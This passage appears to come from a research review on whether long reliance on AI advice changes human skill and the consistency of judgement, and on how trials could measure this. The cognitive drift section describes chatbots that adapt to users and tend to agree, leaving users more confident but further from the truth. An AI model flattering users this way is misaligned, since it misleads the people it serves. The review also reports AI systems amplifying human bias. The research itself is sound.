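|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Online participants | Part of a 13–15 minute session | Immediately | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues | High-school students | A few practice sessions | Soon afterwards | Worse with an ordinary chatbot |
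| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced doctors | About three months | On days without AI, while use continued | Worse |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Doctors at two levels of experience | About 100 examinations | After removal | No clear change |
| Okumura and colleagues | Doctors with high and low detection rates | Up to three years | In rooms without AI, while use continued | No decline |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Trainee doctors | Whole training period | Next 1,000 examinations | Better |
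| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Support agents | Up to about five months | During outages | Better |

Longer exposure to AI advice isn't associated with a larger drop in performance when the advice is removed. People did worse after 15 minutes with a chatbot but no worse after three years with polyp software. The tasks also differed, so this comparison doesn't rule out a gradual decline in any one job.

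Expertise explains some of the pattern. Less skilled support agents had the most to learn from the suggestions, and the trainees in Kraków may have learned to look more carefully, while the experienced doctors in Poland had little to learn and could lose a skill they already had. But the students in Turkey were novices, and they did worse once the help was removed. The content of the advice and what people do with it probably matter at least as much as expertise. The support agents read usable replies, adopted about 38 per cent of them on average and answered the customer themselves, whereas the students could copy an answer without understanding it. Only Bastani and colleagues randomly varied the form of the help, so this explanation has good support for schoolwork but is still a conjecture for professionals.

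Differences in when doctors were tested could reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results, as Pedersen and colleagues propose, but they don't explain why detection did not fall in Japan, where doctors also alternated between AI and unaided work. Explaining all three results would also require that the Polish doctors were still adjusting after three months, or that the suspended screening programme caused much of the decline in their detection. The second explanation seems at least as likely as the first.

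Researchers have also not tested whether losses recover with practice, or whether the same software can teach novices while weakening experts. A randomised study could answer the second question by giving novices and experts the tool and then testing them without it. To answer the first, researchers would have to keep testing professionals for weeks after the software was gone, alongside colleagues who had never had it, and none of these studies did so. If AI did cause the fall in Poland, it is therefore unknown how long the doctors would have needed to get back to 28 per cent.

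## What cognitive coherence is and what is known about its change

The studies of withdrawn advice measured how often people were right or how much work they got done. Neither measure shows whether a person's judgements fit together. Suppose two doctors each get 75 of 100 scans right and see the same scans again a month later. One would give the same answers. The other would change 20 of them, correcting ten errors and making ten new ones, and would again get 75 right. The doctors are equally accurate, but the second doctor's patients could get a different diagnosis on a different day, which matters to them.

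Cognitive coherence is the fit among a person's judgements and between their decision and their reading of the case. Some researchers test it as logical consistency, for example by checking whether a person gives the same case the same answer twice. Others study how people's view of the evidence shifts to fit the choice they are moving towards. More recently, researchers have asked people whether a decision feels like their own. AI advice could raise coherence in one of these senses and lower it in another, so each needs its own measure.

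### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence, which is how consistent judgements are with one another, from correspondence, which is how well they match the facts. A doctor who puts the probability of pneumonia at 70 per cent and the probability of no pneumonia at 50 per cent is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100. Anyone can see this without examining the patient. A doctor who says 90 and 10 is coherent but may still misjudge the patient's condition.

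Automation has made coherence much more important for pilots. Early airmail pilots followed railway tracks and judged heights by eye, so their safety depended on reading uncertain cues correctly. A modern pilot flying through cloud relies on instruments that are almost always accurate, and has to check that the readings, settings and flight mode are consistent with one another. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus near Strasbourg apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, and it flew into a mountain. The crew couldn't see the ground, but they could have discovered the danger by noticing that the mode didn't match their plan.

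People sometimes perceive coherence that isn't there. In the simulator experiments by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots who had shut down an engine remembered several indicators confirming that it was on fire, but those indicators had not been present.

Checking for coherence protects pilots because their instruments are very reliable, but it gives less protection to people using AI advice, which is often wrong. A judge whose decisions always agreed with Virginia's risk score would have been consistent, but the score predicted reoffending only slightly better than chance.

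### The same answer to the same case

The simplest test of consistency is to give a person the same cases twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their answers, and count how many answers change. When a person gives probabilities for a set of outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, researchers can measure how far the total is from 100 per cent. Professionals are often inconsistent on repeated cases. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which pathologists' two assessments of the same biopsy correlated at only 0.61. In another, software experts' estimates of how long the same task would take differed by 71 per cent.

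Advice can make people look more consistent without improving their judgement. Suppose a doctor working alone reverses 20 per cent of answers when cases are repeated. The doctor then gets an AI adviser that always gives the same answer to the same case, and follows it on 60 per cent of cases. Those answers never change, so reversals can occur only in the other 40 per cent:

reversals with advice = 0.40 × 20 = 8 per cent

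The doctor is more consistent only because of the software's advice. The doctor's own judgement has not improved, so the reversal rate returns to 20 per cent when the software is off. The lower rate also does not mean that the decisions are right. If the doctor follows wrong advice in some cases, the doctor makes the same mistakes both times, and the test counts them as consistent answers.

The calculation assumes that the doctor follows the advice on the same cases each time. If the doctor follows it on a random 60 per cent of cases each time, some cases will get the machine's answer once and the doctor's own answer once. If those answers differ a quarter of the time, the reversal rate is about 15 per cent, and most of the gain disappears. A software update could also reduce the gain. If a new version answers 10 per cent of the followed cases differently, the reversal rate rises from the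 original 8 per cent to 14 per cent.

Researchers therefore need to measure coherence both while people can see the advice (assisted coherence) and when they can't (unaided coherence), because only unaided coherence shows whether the person has changed.

### Agreement between people

Many organisations care more about whether different employees would treat the same case alike than about whether each employee is consistent. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited 643 people online to test ways of increasing agreement between people. Participants estimated the prices of 30 New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. Some reviewed their estimates one at a time, with or without seeing a computer model's estimate. Others compared pairs of apartments, which the software chose either at random or because the participant had ranked the two differently than most people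 would.

The table shows how much closer the estimates moved to the true prices (accuracy) and to the average participant's estimates (agreement).

| Method of review | Estimates changed | Gain in accuracy | Gain in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 29% | $7,564 | $2,271 |
| One by one, with machine advice | 67% | $104,863 | $122,188 |
| Random pairs | 29% | $422 | −$7,773 |
| Pairs ranked unusually | 39% | $33,132 | $26,486 |
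| Pairs ranked unusually, and participants told so | 43% | $28,054 | $26,314 |

Machine advice had by far the largest effect on agreement, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that steering everyone towards the same advice "trivially" makes their answers more alike. Suppose two people value an apartment at $900,000 and $1.2 million, and both move a third of the way towards advice of $1.5 million. Their new estimates are $1.1 million and $1.3 million, which are $200,000 apart instead of $300,000. If the apartment is worth $1 million, the first person is no closer to the truth and the second is further away. The advice in the experiment improved accuracy because the model was fairly good.

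The paired comparisons are better evidence about people's own judgement, because the software didn't suggest a price. A participant might have valued one apartment at $600,000 and another at $900,000, although most people would think the first was worth more. The participant then saw the two side by side and had to decide whether both estimates could be right. The gains from these comparisons were between a fifth and a third as large as those from machine advice, and the comparisons worked just as well when nobody told participants that their ranking was unusual.

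The gain depended on software choosing the right pairs, since random pairs didn't help. Participants typically finished in about 15 minutes, and none were tested later on new apartments. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reviewing estimates in pairs, or seeing machine advice, would make people more consistent when working alone.

### How the evidence shifts to fit a choice

Evidence and decisions influence each other. *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (Simon and Holyoak, 2002) traces this idea from older theories in social psychology to models of "constraint satisfaction". These models represent the options and the evidence as a network of linked points. Points that support each other become more active together and make conflicting points less active, until the network settles into a state where most points are consistent with each other. As a person begins to favour an option,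 the evidence for it therefore seems stronger and the evidence against it weaker. Psychologists call this change a coherence shift.

Carpenter, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making*, describe a hypothetical graduate choosing between two jobs. The first job has a private office and a short commute, but a slightly low salary and little holiday. The second has the opposite strengths. The graduate gives each feature an importance weight and an appeal rating. Multiplying each feature's weight by its rating and adding the results gives the job's score. The table shows the first job's score early in the decision and later.

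| Feature | Early: weight × rating | Later: weight × rating |
|---|---|---|
| Private office | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| 18-minute commute | 2 × −1 = −2 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Slightly low salary | 3 × −2 = −6 | 2 × −1 = −2 |
| Little holiday | 2 × −1 = −2 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | 2 | 18 |

Over the same period, the rival job's score falls from −2 to below −20. The choice was close at first and has become easy, although neither offer has changed.

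Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, found such shifts in an experiment with similar job offers. Eighty students rated job features before they knew about the offers and again after choosing. The researchers made one job more attractive by placing it in a lively part of town, and most students chose it. Their ratings of the other features also moved in that job's favour, though a good location doesn't make a cubicle more pleasant or a commute shorter.

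A second experiment tested whether ratings shifted only to justify a decision already made. The researchers told another 80 students to postpone their choice because one of the companies might be taken over. Ratings had already shifted by then among students who went on to choose the better-paid job. The shift among those who chose the other job was too small to confirm.

Judgements of fact also shift. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read (2004) gave participants a complicated legal case. The participants' evaluations of the evidence moved to fit the verdict they were leaning towards, and moved again if they changed their minds. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Holyoak and Simon, in which changing one piece of evidence altered people's conclusions about the others, including unrelated ones.

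An AI recommendation might work like the lively location, by tipping a close decision and changing how the person sees everything else. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) builds this possibility into a mathematical model, in which a recommendation changes how relevant a person thinks each feature of the case is. People in the model adjust these beliefs towards the AI's answer if they tend to trust it, and away from that answer if they distrust it. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008) measured how valid people thought each cue was before, during and after a judgement, which is closely related to relevance in the model. Constraint satisfaction predicts that these validity ratings will move to support the favoured answer. If this applies to an AI adviser, people may come to think it more reliable because it agreed with them.

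It probably matters whether people see the advice before or after they form a view. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) argue that people interpret new information to support an initial leaning even before they commit to a choice. Advice shown from the start may create that leaning, while advice shown after a person has formed a view becomes one more piece of evidence to interpret. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on people using AI to diagnose themselves, suggests that advice matching their first guess may make them more confident even if other explanations remain plausible, and that they may discount advice that contradicts that guess.

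Contradictory advice can still be useful. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support on trained medical responders making urgent treatment decisions. Their diagnoses improved significantly when the AI gave recommendations with a summary of the information, but not when it gave only the summary. Recommendations that conflicted with a responder's first decision often led them to reconsider a choice made with little information. In such cases, advice helps by disrupting a coherent view of the situation that the person formed too early.

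A coherence shift can therefore make someone more confident without giving them any better reason to be. It may also make them feel better. Carpenter and colleagues found that conflicting features make a choice unpleasant. People whose ratings shifted came to find the decisions less difficult, and their skin conductance, a sign of physical arousal, fell. An adviser that settles a hard case could offer the same relief, which would give people a reason other than accuracy to accept its advice.

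### Measuring a shift and how long it lasts

Researchers usually measure a shift by having people rate the options, choose between them and rate them again. Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe the resulting change as highly robust after more than 60 years of research. However, random variation in ratings can account for part of the measured change. Suppose someone slightly prefers one job but happens to rate both at 5. They choose the job they prefer, then rate it 6 and the other 5. The ratings have spread apart although the person preferred that job all along. Researchers can estimate this effect by having another group give both sets of ratings before making a choice.

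Most shifts seem to fade quickly. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the job experiment with 28 students and asked them to rate the features again a week later. The ratings had returned to about where they began. In a second experiment, 82 students made two job choices and gave new ratings within about 15 minutes. The shift had disappeared in three of the four groups of choosers, but not among those who had chosen the better-paid job in the first pair, perhaps because they had accepted a long commute and a cubicle for the money.

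Shifts may not always fade like this. If they did, each use of AI advice would leave a person's view of the evidence much as it was. The students made only one or two imaginary choices each, with nothing at stake, and Simon and colleagues expect longer-lasting changes when people meet unfamiliar features or keep going back over a decision. They explain the fading by saying that a single decision changes how active the points in the network are, but not the more durable links between them. Seeing the AI emphasise the same feature every day might eventually change those links in a radiologist, but this is only a guess, because the experiments didn't test repetition.

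Some evidence suggests that AI can affect how people weigh information beyond a single case. In experiments with lay investors and property professionals, explanations of an AI's predictions changed how participants used the available information and how they understood the task more broadly. Confirmation bias affected these changes, so misconceptions could persist or accumulate.

### Whether a decision feels like one's own

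The preprint *Beyond Optimization* (2026) uses the term "perceptual integrity" for how far people feel that a decision is coherent, understandable and their own. In its experiment, 602 people recruited online completed a single hiring scenario. They chose a project manager from four candidates after seeing an AI's recommendation and a short justification. One group had to accept the recommendation, and the other could change or override it. Both groups then rated 21 statements, such as "The decision aligns with how I interpret the situation", on a scale from 1 to 5.

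After the exclusion of 27 people, the average was 3.28 in the forced group and 3.65 in the free group, with standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.68. The preprint gives the standardised difference (Cohen's d) as 0.38 and the test statistic (t) as 4.21. These don't follow from the averages. If the groups were about equal in size,

d = (3.65 − 3.28) / 0.695 = 0.53

t = 0.53 × √(575 / 4) = 6.4

The check that participants noticed whether they had a choice has a similar problem. The preprint reports a t of 10.21, but its averages imply about 16.5. Either the averages or the test results must be wrong, and the published figures don't show which. The forced group scored lower in both cases, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to use.

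Even if the figures were correct, they would show little about AI advice, because both groups received the same recommendation. The experiment measured the effect of being forced to accept it. Participants who had to accept it but preferred another candidate could hardly say that the decision reflected their own view. The study also relied entirely on self-report and covered only one decision. The preprint lists research in organisations and over longer periods as future work.

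Self-report is a particular problem here because people often don't know how much advice has influenced them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes earlier research in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice while believing they had decided for themselves, so their decisions would score well on a questionnaire about authorship. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) handles this by separately measuring what people think of an AI, whether they recognise its influence and how much their decisions change.

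Researchers could also record the person's reading of each case and compare it with the decision. Suppose a doctor treats an infection when its probability is above 50 per cent, and puts a patient's probability at 30 per cent. The AI recommends treatment, and the doctor decides to treat. The decision fits the doctor's reading if they now put the probability at 60 per cent, but if they still put it at 30, they have followed the AI against their own judgement. The share of decisions that contradict the doctor's own reading measures incoherence in a way that doesn't depend on how the doctor feels.

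This measure can also miss problems, because a doctor who accepts the advice first may then raise the probability to justify it, as would happen in a coherence shift. The first reading, made before the advice appeared, is therefore also worth keeping.

### Learning an adviser's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether an AI's bias spreads to its users over hundreds of trials. In one experiment, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half the sets were more sad, but the AI called 65 per cent of all sets sad. On each of 300 trials, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

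The first answers are the most informative, because participants gave them before seeing the AI's answer for that set. Participants called 49.9 per cent of the sets sad before working with the AI, 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials with it and 61.4 per cent in the last. A comparison group that saw other people's answers showed no clear change. The participants who worked with the AI had therefore learned from it rather than just deferring to it.

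People can also learn from an accurate AI. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After practice with an accurate AI, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. A biased AI made their estimates more biased. Participants thought the accurate AI had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

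Both tasks measured people's first answers while the AI was still taking part. A third experiment came closer to testing people without the AI's help. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of whom were white men. Afterwards they chose white men 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. The share didn't rise in a group that looked at abstract patterns. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these changes would last.

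None of the experiments established whether people became more consistent. A learned bias could make them more consistent without making them any better at reading faces. Suppose someone can't tell whether a set of faces is happy or sad and guesses "sad" half the time. If they see the set twice, their answers will differ 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 per cent of the time. If they learn to guess "sad" 80 per cent of the time, their answers will differ only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time.

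### Feedback loops

Glickman and Sharot trained the AI in the faces experiment on the answers of 50 earlier participants. Those participants had a slight bias, calling 53 per cent of the sets sad, and the AI amplified it, calling 65 per cent sad. New participants' answers then moved towards the AI's. The bias could grow again if the next AI were trained on those answers, but the researchers ran only one cycle.

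The exaggeration seems to come from inconsistency in the human answers. When Glickman and Sharot trained the AI on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced a bias of the same size. When they trained it on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "sad", it called every set sad. If there is no other pattern to learn, a model matches the data best by always giving the more common answer. An organisation that trains a model on its staff's past decisions may therefore get a more biased model if those decisions are inconsistent.

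Other evidence on such loops is mixed. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. But a short review in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) mentions an experiment in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

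Records of real forecasts also don't show human biases converging with those of AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases of human forecasters and language models across types of question. The correlation between them was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. If people had increasingly adopted the models' biases, the correlation should have stayed high. The types of question may have changed too, so the fall doesn't prove that people resisted the AI's influence. The high correlation before the release, when forecasters could not have been copying ChatGPT, shows that similar human and AI errors are weak evidence of a feedback loop, because models learn from what people have already written.

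### Repeated predictions

AI can also affect decisions by predicting what people will do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The prediction was already fixed when they chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

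In the second of four studies, between 42 and 45 per cent of participants took only one box when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15 per cent when a random device had filled the box. Naito and Shirado explain this difference partly by "internal coherence", which they define as a tendency to act as one expects to act. Someone who expects to take one box, and believes the AI has predicted this, may then do so and give up the extra dollar. Naito and Shirado did not measure this tendency directly, but inferred it because people who took one box and people who took two had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy.

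Participants in the fourth study played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each. For one group, the AI always predicted that participants would take both boxes, so the second box was always empty. Fewer people chose only that box as the rounds went on, but 31 per cent still did in the last round and earned nothing. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15 per cent in the earlier study's random condition, and conclude that the AI's influence can persist despite repeated failure.

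Feedback clearly reduced the effect, but five rounds were too few to show where it would have levelled off. The comparison group made only one choice, so some of the difference may come from playing repeatedly. In the third study, which used everyday scenarios, a human expert's predictions had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's, so the effect isn't specific to AI. The experiment still shows that acting consistently with one's own expectations can leave people worse off.

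### Cognitive drift as a proposal

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) suggests that cognitive and behavioural drift might occur over much longer periods. It defines cognitive drift as a gradual change in a person's beliefs, confidence and ways of interpreting information, caused by continuing interaction with an AI and often unnoticed by the person. Behavioural drift is the corresponding change in what people do, such as checking the AI's answers less often.

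In the proposed mechanism, the conversation steadily narrows. A user's existing beliefs shape the questions they ask, the chatbot adapts its answers to the user and tends to agree, and the user becomes more confident without learning anything new. The user's beliefs could become more coherent, as they all come to support one another, while moving further from the truth.

This is a framework for research and includes no new data. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call its central claims conjectures. People's views also change without AI, so to establish drift, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who didn't use it. The mechanism fits a chatbot that remembers its user much better than a bail score, which gives every judge the same number for the same defendant. Professionals who use a fixed system might still change over time, but for other reasons.

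### Three predictions for long exposure

Long use of AI advice could make a person's own judgements more consistent, make them less consistent, or leave them unchanged, with decisions more consistent only while the advice is on the screen. The table applies these possibilities to the doctor who at first reversed 20 per cent of answers when working alone. It assumes that after a year the doctor still follows a stable adviser on the same 60 per cent of cases. The changes in the doctor's unaided reversal rate are invented.

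| Prediction | Reversals without advice | Reversals with advice |
|---|---|---|
| More coherent | 10% | 4% |
| Coherent only while advised | 20% | 8% |
| Less coherent | 30% | 12% |

In all three cases, the doctor reversed 20 per cent of decisions before getting advice and reverses fewer with it. As with accuracy, monitoring only assisted decisions could hide a decline in the doctor's own judgement.

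The best support for the idea that advice may make people more coherent is that they learn from accurate advisers. Participants in the dots experiment improved their own first estimates, and customer-support agents stayed more productive during software outages. A stable adviser may teach people a rule they can apply to every case. However, these studies measured accuracy and productivity, and people can improve on both without becoming more consistent.

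Coherence could fall if people lose practice, as the loss of accuracy in some studies after the AI was withdrawn might suggest. It could also fall if they learn only part of the AI's rule. A radiologist might adopt the AI's threshold for one type of shadow but keep their own for another, and so treat two similar patients differently. This is plausible, but none of the studies tested it by giving people the same cases again after long exposure to the AI.

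The prediction that people will be more coherent only while advised needs the fewest assumptions. Following an adviser that gives the same advice on the same case lowers the reversal rate even if the person learns nothing, and coherence shifts fade quickly, which suggests that one decision may have little lasting effect. But in the faces experiment, participants' own first answers changed within 300 trials, which is evidence against the strictest version of this prediction. The safest expectation is therefore that people will answer the same case more consistently mainly while they are advised, and will also learn somewhat where the adviser's pattern is easy to pick up.

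The result may also depend on which kind of coherence a researcher measures. If a hospital required its doctors to follow a stable AI system in every case, their decisions would be consistent from one day to the next. But the doctors might disagree with many of those decisions, and their actions would then match their own judgement of the case less closely than before.

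## How a study could settle the question

To find out whether long use of AI advice changes people's judgement, researchers have to follow people who have used it for months, compare them with similar people who have not, and test both groups with and without the advice. Few trials come close to this design. Wang and Baiocchi's review covers 274 randomised trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. All of them included people who received advice more than once, but only 51 examined whether the effect of the advice changed with exposure or lasted after the advice was withdrawn.

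Three-quarters of the trials used laboratory tasks or written cases, and 68 took place during real work. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. An AI tool searched for the papers and extracted the data. Wang then checked its answers by hand and changed 36 of those about repeated exposure. The count of 51 may therefore not be exact, but most trials clearly did not address the issue.

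A study that follows people for longer would also need to test their ability to reason without the AI. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that studies of repeated use have mostly examined whether people rely on the AI appropriately, rather than whether they keep this ability.

### Why randomising case by case can mislead

In 52 of the 274 trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, so the same person had advice on some cases and not on others. The Dane County bail trial worked this way. This method prevents differences between people from distorting the comparison, but it assumes that advice on one case has no effect on the next. If receiving advice changes how people decide later cases, such a trial can't show how they would decide with advice on every case or on none, because everyone in it has had some advice.

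Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for a person who develops automation bias. In a long trial, the gap between the trial's estimate and the true effect of advising on every case approaches

error = −(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β

Here p is the share of cases that come with advice, and μ is the probability that the machine is right. β is the strength of the habit, meaning how much full exposure raises the person's probability of agreeing with the machine.

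Suppose p is 0.5, μ is 0.8 and β is 0.2. A doctor would agree with the machine on 60 per cent of cases without seeing its advice, and on 70 per cent when first shown it. With advice on every case, the habit adds 20 points and agreement reaches 90 per cent. In the trial, the doctor gets half the exposure, so the habit adds only 10 points.

| | Agrees with the machine | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
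| No advice | 60% | 56% |
| Advised cases in the trial | 80% | 68% |
| Advice on every case | 90% | 74% |

On yes-or-no cases, a person is right 80 per cent of the time when they agree with this machine and 20 per cent of the time when they disagree, so each extra 10 percentage points of agreement raises accuracy by 6 points. The trial finds a gain of 12 points, but a hospital that used the advice on every case would eventually gain 18. The formula gives this 6-point shortfall as −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06.

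Alert fatigue produces an error in the other direction. With a β of −0.2 and the other values unchanged, the trial overstates the benefit by 1.2 points. If the doctor instead learns calibrated reliance, the trial understates it by 10 points. Researchers therefore can't correct the estimate unless they know how people are changing, and this kind of trial gives them no simple way to find out. The formulas also assume that people's unaided decisions stay the same, so they leave out any error from deskilling.

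Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Lydia Liu reach a similar conclusion in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They imagine two identical judges and two ways of dividing the same cases between them. Either both judges see a risk score on half their cases, or one always sees it and the other never does. If judges follow the score more when they see it more often, the estimated effect on their decisions is larger when one judge always sees it, by

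gap = a × r / 2

where a is how much full exposure raises the probability of following the score, and r is the average difference between the recommended decision and the judge's own. If a is 0.4 and r is 0.3, the gap is 6 percentage points. Judges may also have a limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings and follow them less as they see more. In that case, randomising case by case overstates the effect.

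When Raji and Liu applied such assumptions to the Dane County cases, the choice of design changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges followed rules that the researchers chose, so these figures show only how large the error could be.

The researchers in Dane County tested for carryover between cases and found no evidence of it, but Raji and Liu explain why the test could have missed it. The test reshuffles the order of advised and unadvised cases but keeps the share of advised cases the same. If the judge responds to that share, which soon settles at about half, reshuffling changes almost nothing that affects the judge, so the test has little chance of detecting carryover.

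### Staggered starts and withdrawals

The simplest remedy is to randomise people instead of cases, so that some always have advice and others never do. The difference between the two groups is the global effect. But after the first month, nobody in this trial is seeing advice for the first time, so the researchers can't tell how much of the effect comes from habituation.

Starting different groups at different times solves this problem, because each period then has some newcomers to compare with experienced users. Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*, proposed such a design for effects that fade with repetition, as when customers gradually start to ignore a company's promotional messages. Wang and Baiocchi add groups that start with advice and lose it at different times, along with groups that always or never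 have it. They call this design a stepped double wedge.

The table shows a five-month version with 200 people, where A means the group has advice. The group sizes come from Wang and Baiocchi's allocation rule, which minimises the worst-case total error of the four estimates.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advised | A | A | A | A | A | 25 |
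| Never advised | – | – | – | – | – | 30 |
| Starts in month 2 | – | A | A | A | A | 19 |
| Starts in month 3 | – | – | A | A | A | 20 |
| Starts in month 4 | – | – | – | A | A | 21 |
| Starts in month 5 | – | – | – | – | A | 24 |
| Loses advice in month 2 | A | – | – | – | – | 14 |
| Loses advice in month 3 | A | A | – | – | – | 14 |
| Loses advice in month 4 | A | A | A | – | – | 15 |
| Loses advice in month 5 | A | A | A | A | – | 18 |

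By month 4, 43 people have had advice since the start, of whom 25 will keep it throughout and 18 will lose it in month 5. Another 54 have never had it, and 24 of them will start in month 5. The study then estimates the four effects from these comparisons.

| Effect in month 4 | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Immediate | 21 people starting this month, minus 54 never advised so far |
| Habituation | 43 people advised since month 1, minus 21 starting this month |
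| Global | 43 people advised since month 1, minus 54 never advised so far |
| Skilling | 15 people losing advice this month, minus 54 never advised so far |

All the groups work in the same month, so a change in the patients or in the season affects them equally. However, each comparison uses only some of the people. The estimate of the global effect uses 97 of the 200, whereas a trial with only the always-advised and never-advised groups would use all 200.

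The estimate of the skilling effect is the least precise because it is based on 15 people. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points across doctors, the 95 per cent interval for that month extends about 4.6 points either side of the estimate. A 3-point loss would be indistinguishable from chance, although combining several months would help.

Wang and Baiocchi's formulas don't use data from a withdrawal group after its first period without advice, but researchers should keep measuring these groups. If people lose advice in month 2, measuring them until month 5 could show whether lost skill returns with practice, which the colonoscopy studies couldn't establish.

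### When the larger trial is worth its cost

A double wedge avoids the error from carryover but has more random error than randomising case by case, because it compares different people rather than each person with themselves. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs to find how many decision-makers the double wedge needs before its total error is smaller. They compared the designs only on the global effect, averaged over the trial.

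| How people change | Strong carryover (β = 0.2) | Moderate (0.1) | Weak (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | About 175 | About 833 | About 3,678 |
| Alert fatigue (β negative) | About 5,827 | Not at any size tested | Not at any size tested |
| Learning calibrated reliance | Better at every size tested | About 260 | About 1,247 |

With 89 decision-makers, the median in the review, the double wedge would do better only if people were quickly learning when to rely on the advice. A small hospital that wants a single estimate of the overall benefit may therefore be better off accepting a little bias. It could also randomly assign staff to have the advice always or never.

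The double wedge is worth using because it can separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects, which randomising case by case can't do, however large the trial, without strong assumptions about how people change. The thresholds depend on the simulation's settings, such as how much people differ from one another, so a researcher planning a trial should repeat the calculation with figures from a pilot.

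### Measuring coherence

The four effects concern coherence only if researchers measure it as an outcome. The most direct measure is how often people reverse their decisions when they are given the same cases again, as long as they don't recognise them. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) shows how to do this with professionals. The researchers gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints that the examiner had compared about seven months earlier, and didn't say that the pairs were repeats.

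The examiners repeated 89 per cent of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90 per cent of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. Most changed answers became "inconclusive", and changes were concentrated in borderline cases. A test of easy cases would therefore have found almost perfect consistency and had little room to detect a change. When examiners had wrongly judged matching prints to be different, they repeated the error 30 per cent of the time, so researchers need to measure accuracy as well as reversals.

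A study that measures consistency by showing people the same case twice should provide advice both times or neither time. Otherwise, a different answer may only show the effect of the advice. The gap between the two showings should also be much shorter than the study. If a doctor sees a case in January and again in December, a different answer could reflect inconsistency or a year of learning. Showing the pairs a few weeks apart at the end of the year, both to long-term users and to people who never had advice, avoids much of this confusion.

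To check whether a doctor's probabilities add up to 100 per cent, researchers could ask for the chance of pneumonia early in a session and the chance of no pneumonia when the same patient reappears. If they asked both questions together, the doctor could simply subtract the first answer from 100. Advice can also make the answers add up without improving the doctor's judgement, because a doctor who sees "80 per cent" on the screen may copy it and answer 20 to the opposite question.

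To collect evidence ratings, researchers ask doctors how strongly each finding, such as a fever or a shadow on the X-ray, supports the diagnosis. A higher rating for the fever after the AI recommends treatment suggests a coherence shift if the advice contained no information about fever. Researchers also need a comparison group to allow for random variation in the ratings. To look for a lasting change, they would have long-term users and doctors who never had the software rate findings in new cases without AI advice, then compare the two groups' ratings.

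Authorship items ask people how strongly they agree that a decision follows from their own reading of the case. Researchers should use them on unadvised decisions too, because some people give high ratings to everything. Researchers can also compare each decision with the probability the doctor recorded before seeing the advice. Recording a probability first may make the doctor more committed to it, so researchers could ask for one in only a random half of the advised cases and check whether asking changes the decisions.

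Taking four measures both with and without advice gives eight results to test. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5 per cent threshold would be about one in three. Researchers should therefore name one main outcome in advance. The unaided reversal rate is the best candidate, because it doesn't depend on the software's advice or on what people believe about themselves.

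### How many repeat cases

Suppose people who never had advice reverse 20 per cent of their unaided answers, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 26 per cent among long-term users. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of that size. These choices give a multiplier of 7.85 in the standard formula:

pairs per group = 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.74) / (0.26 − 0.20)² ≈ 770

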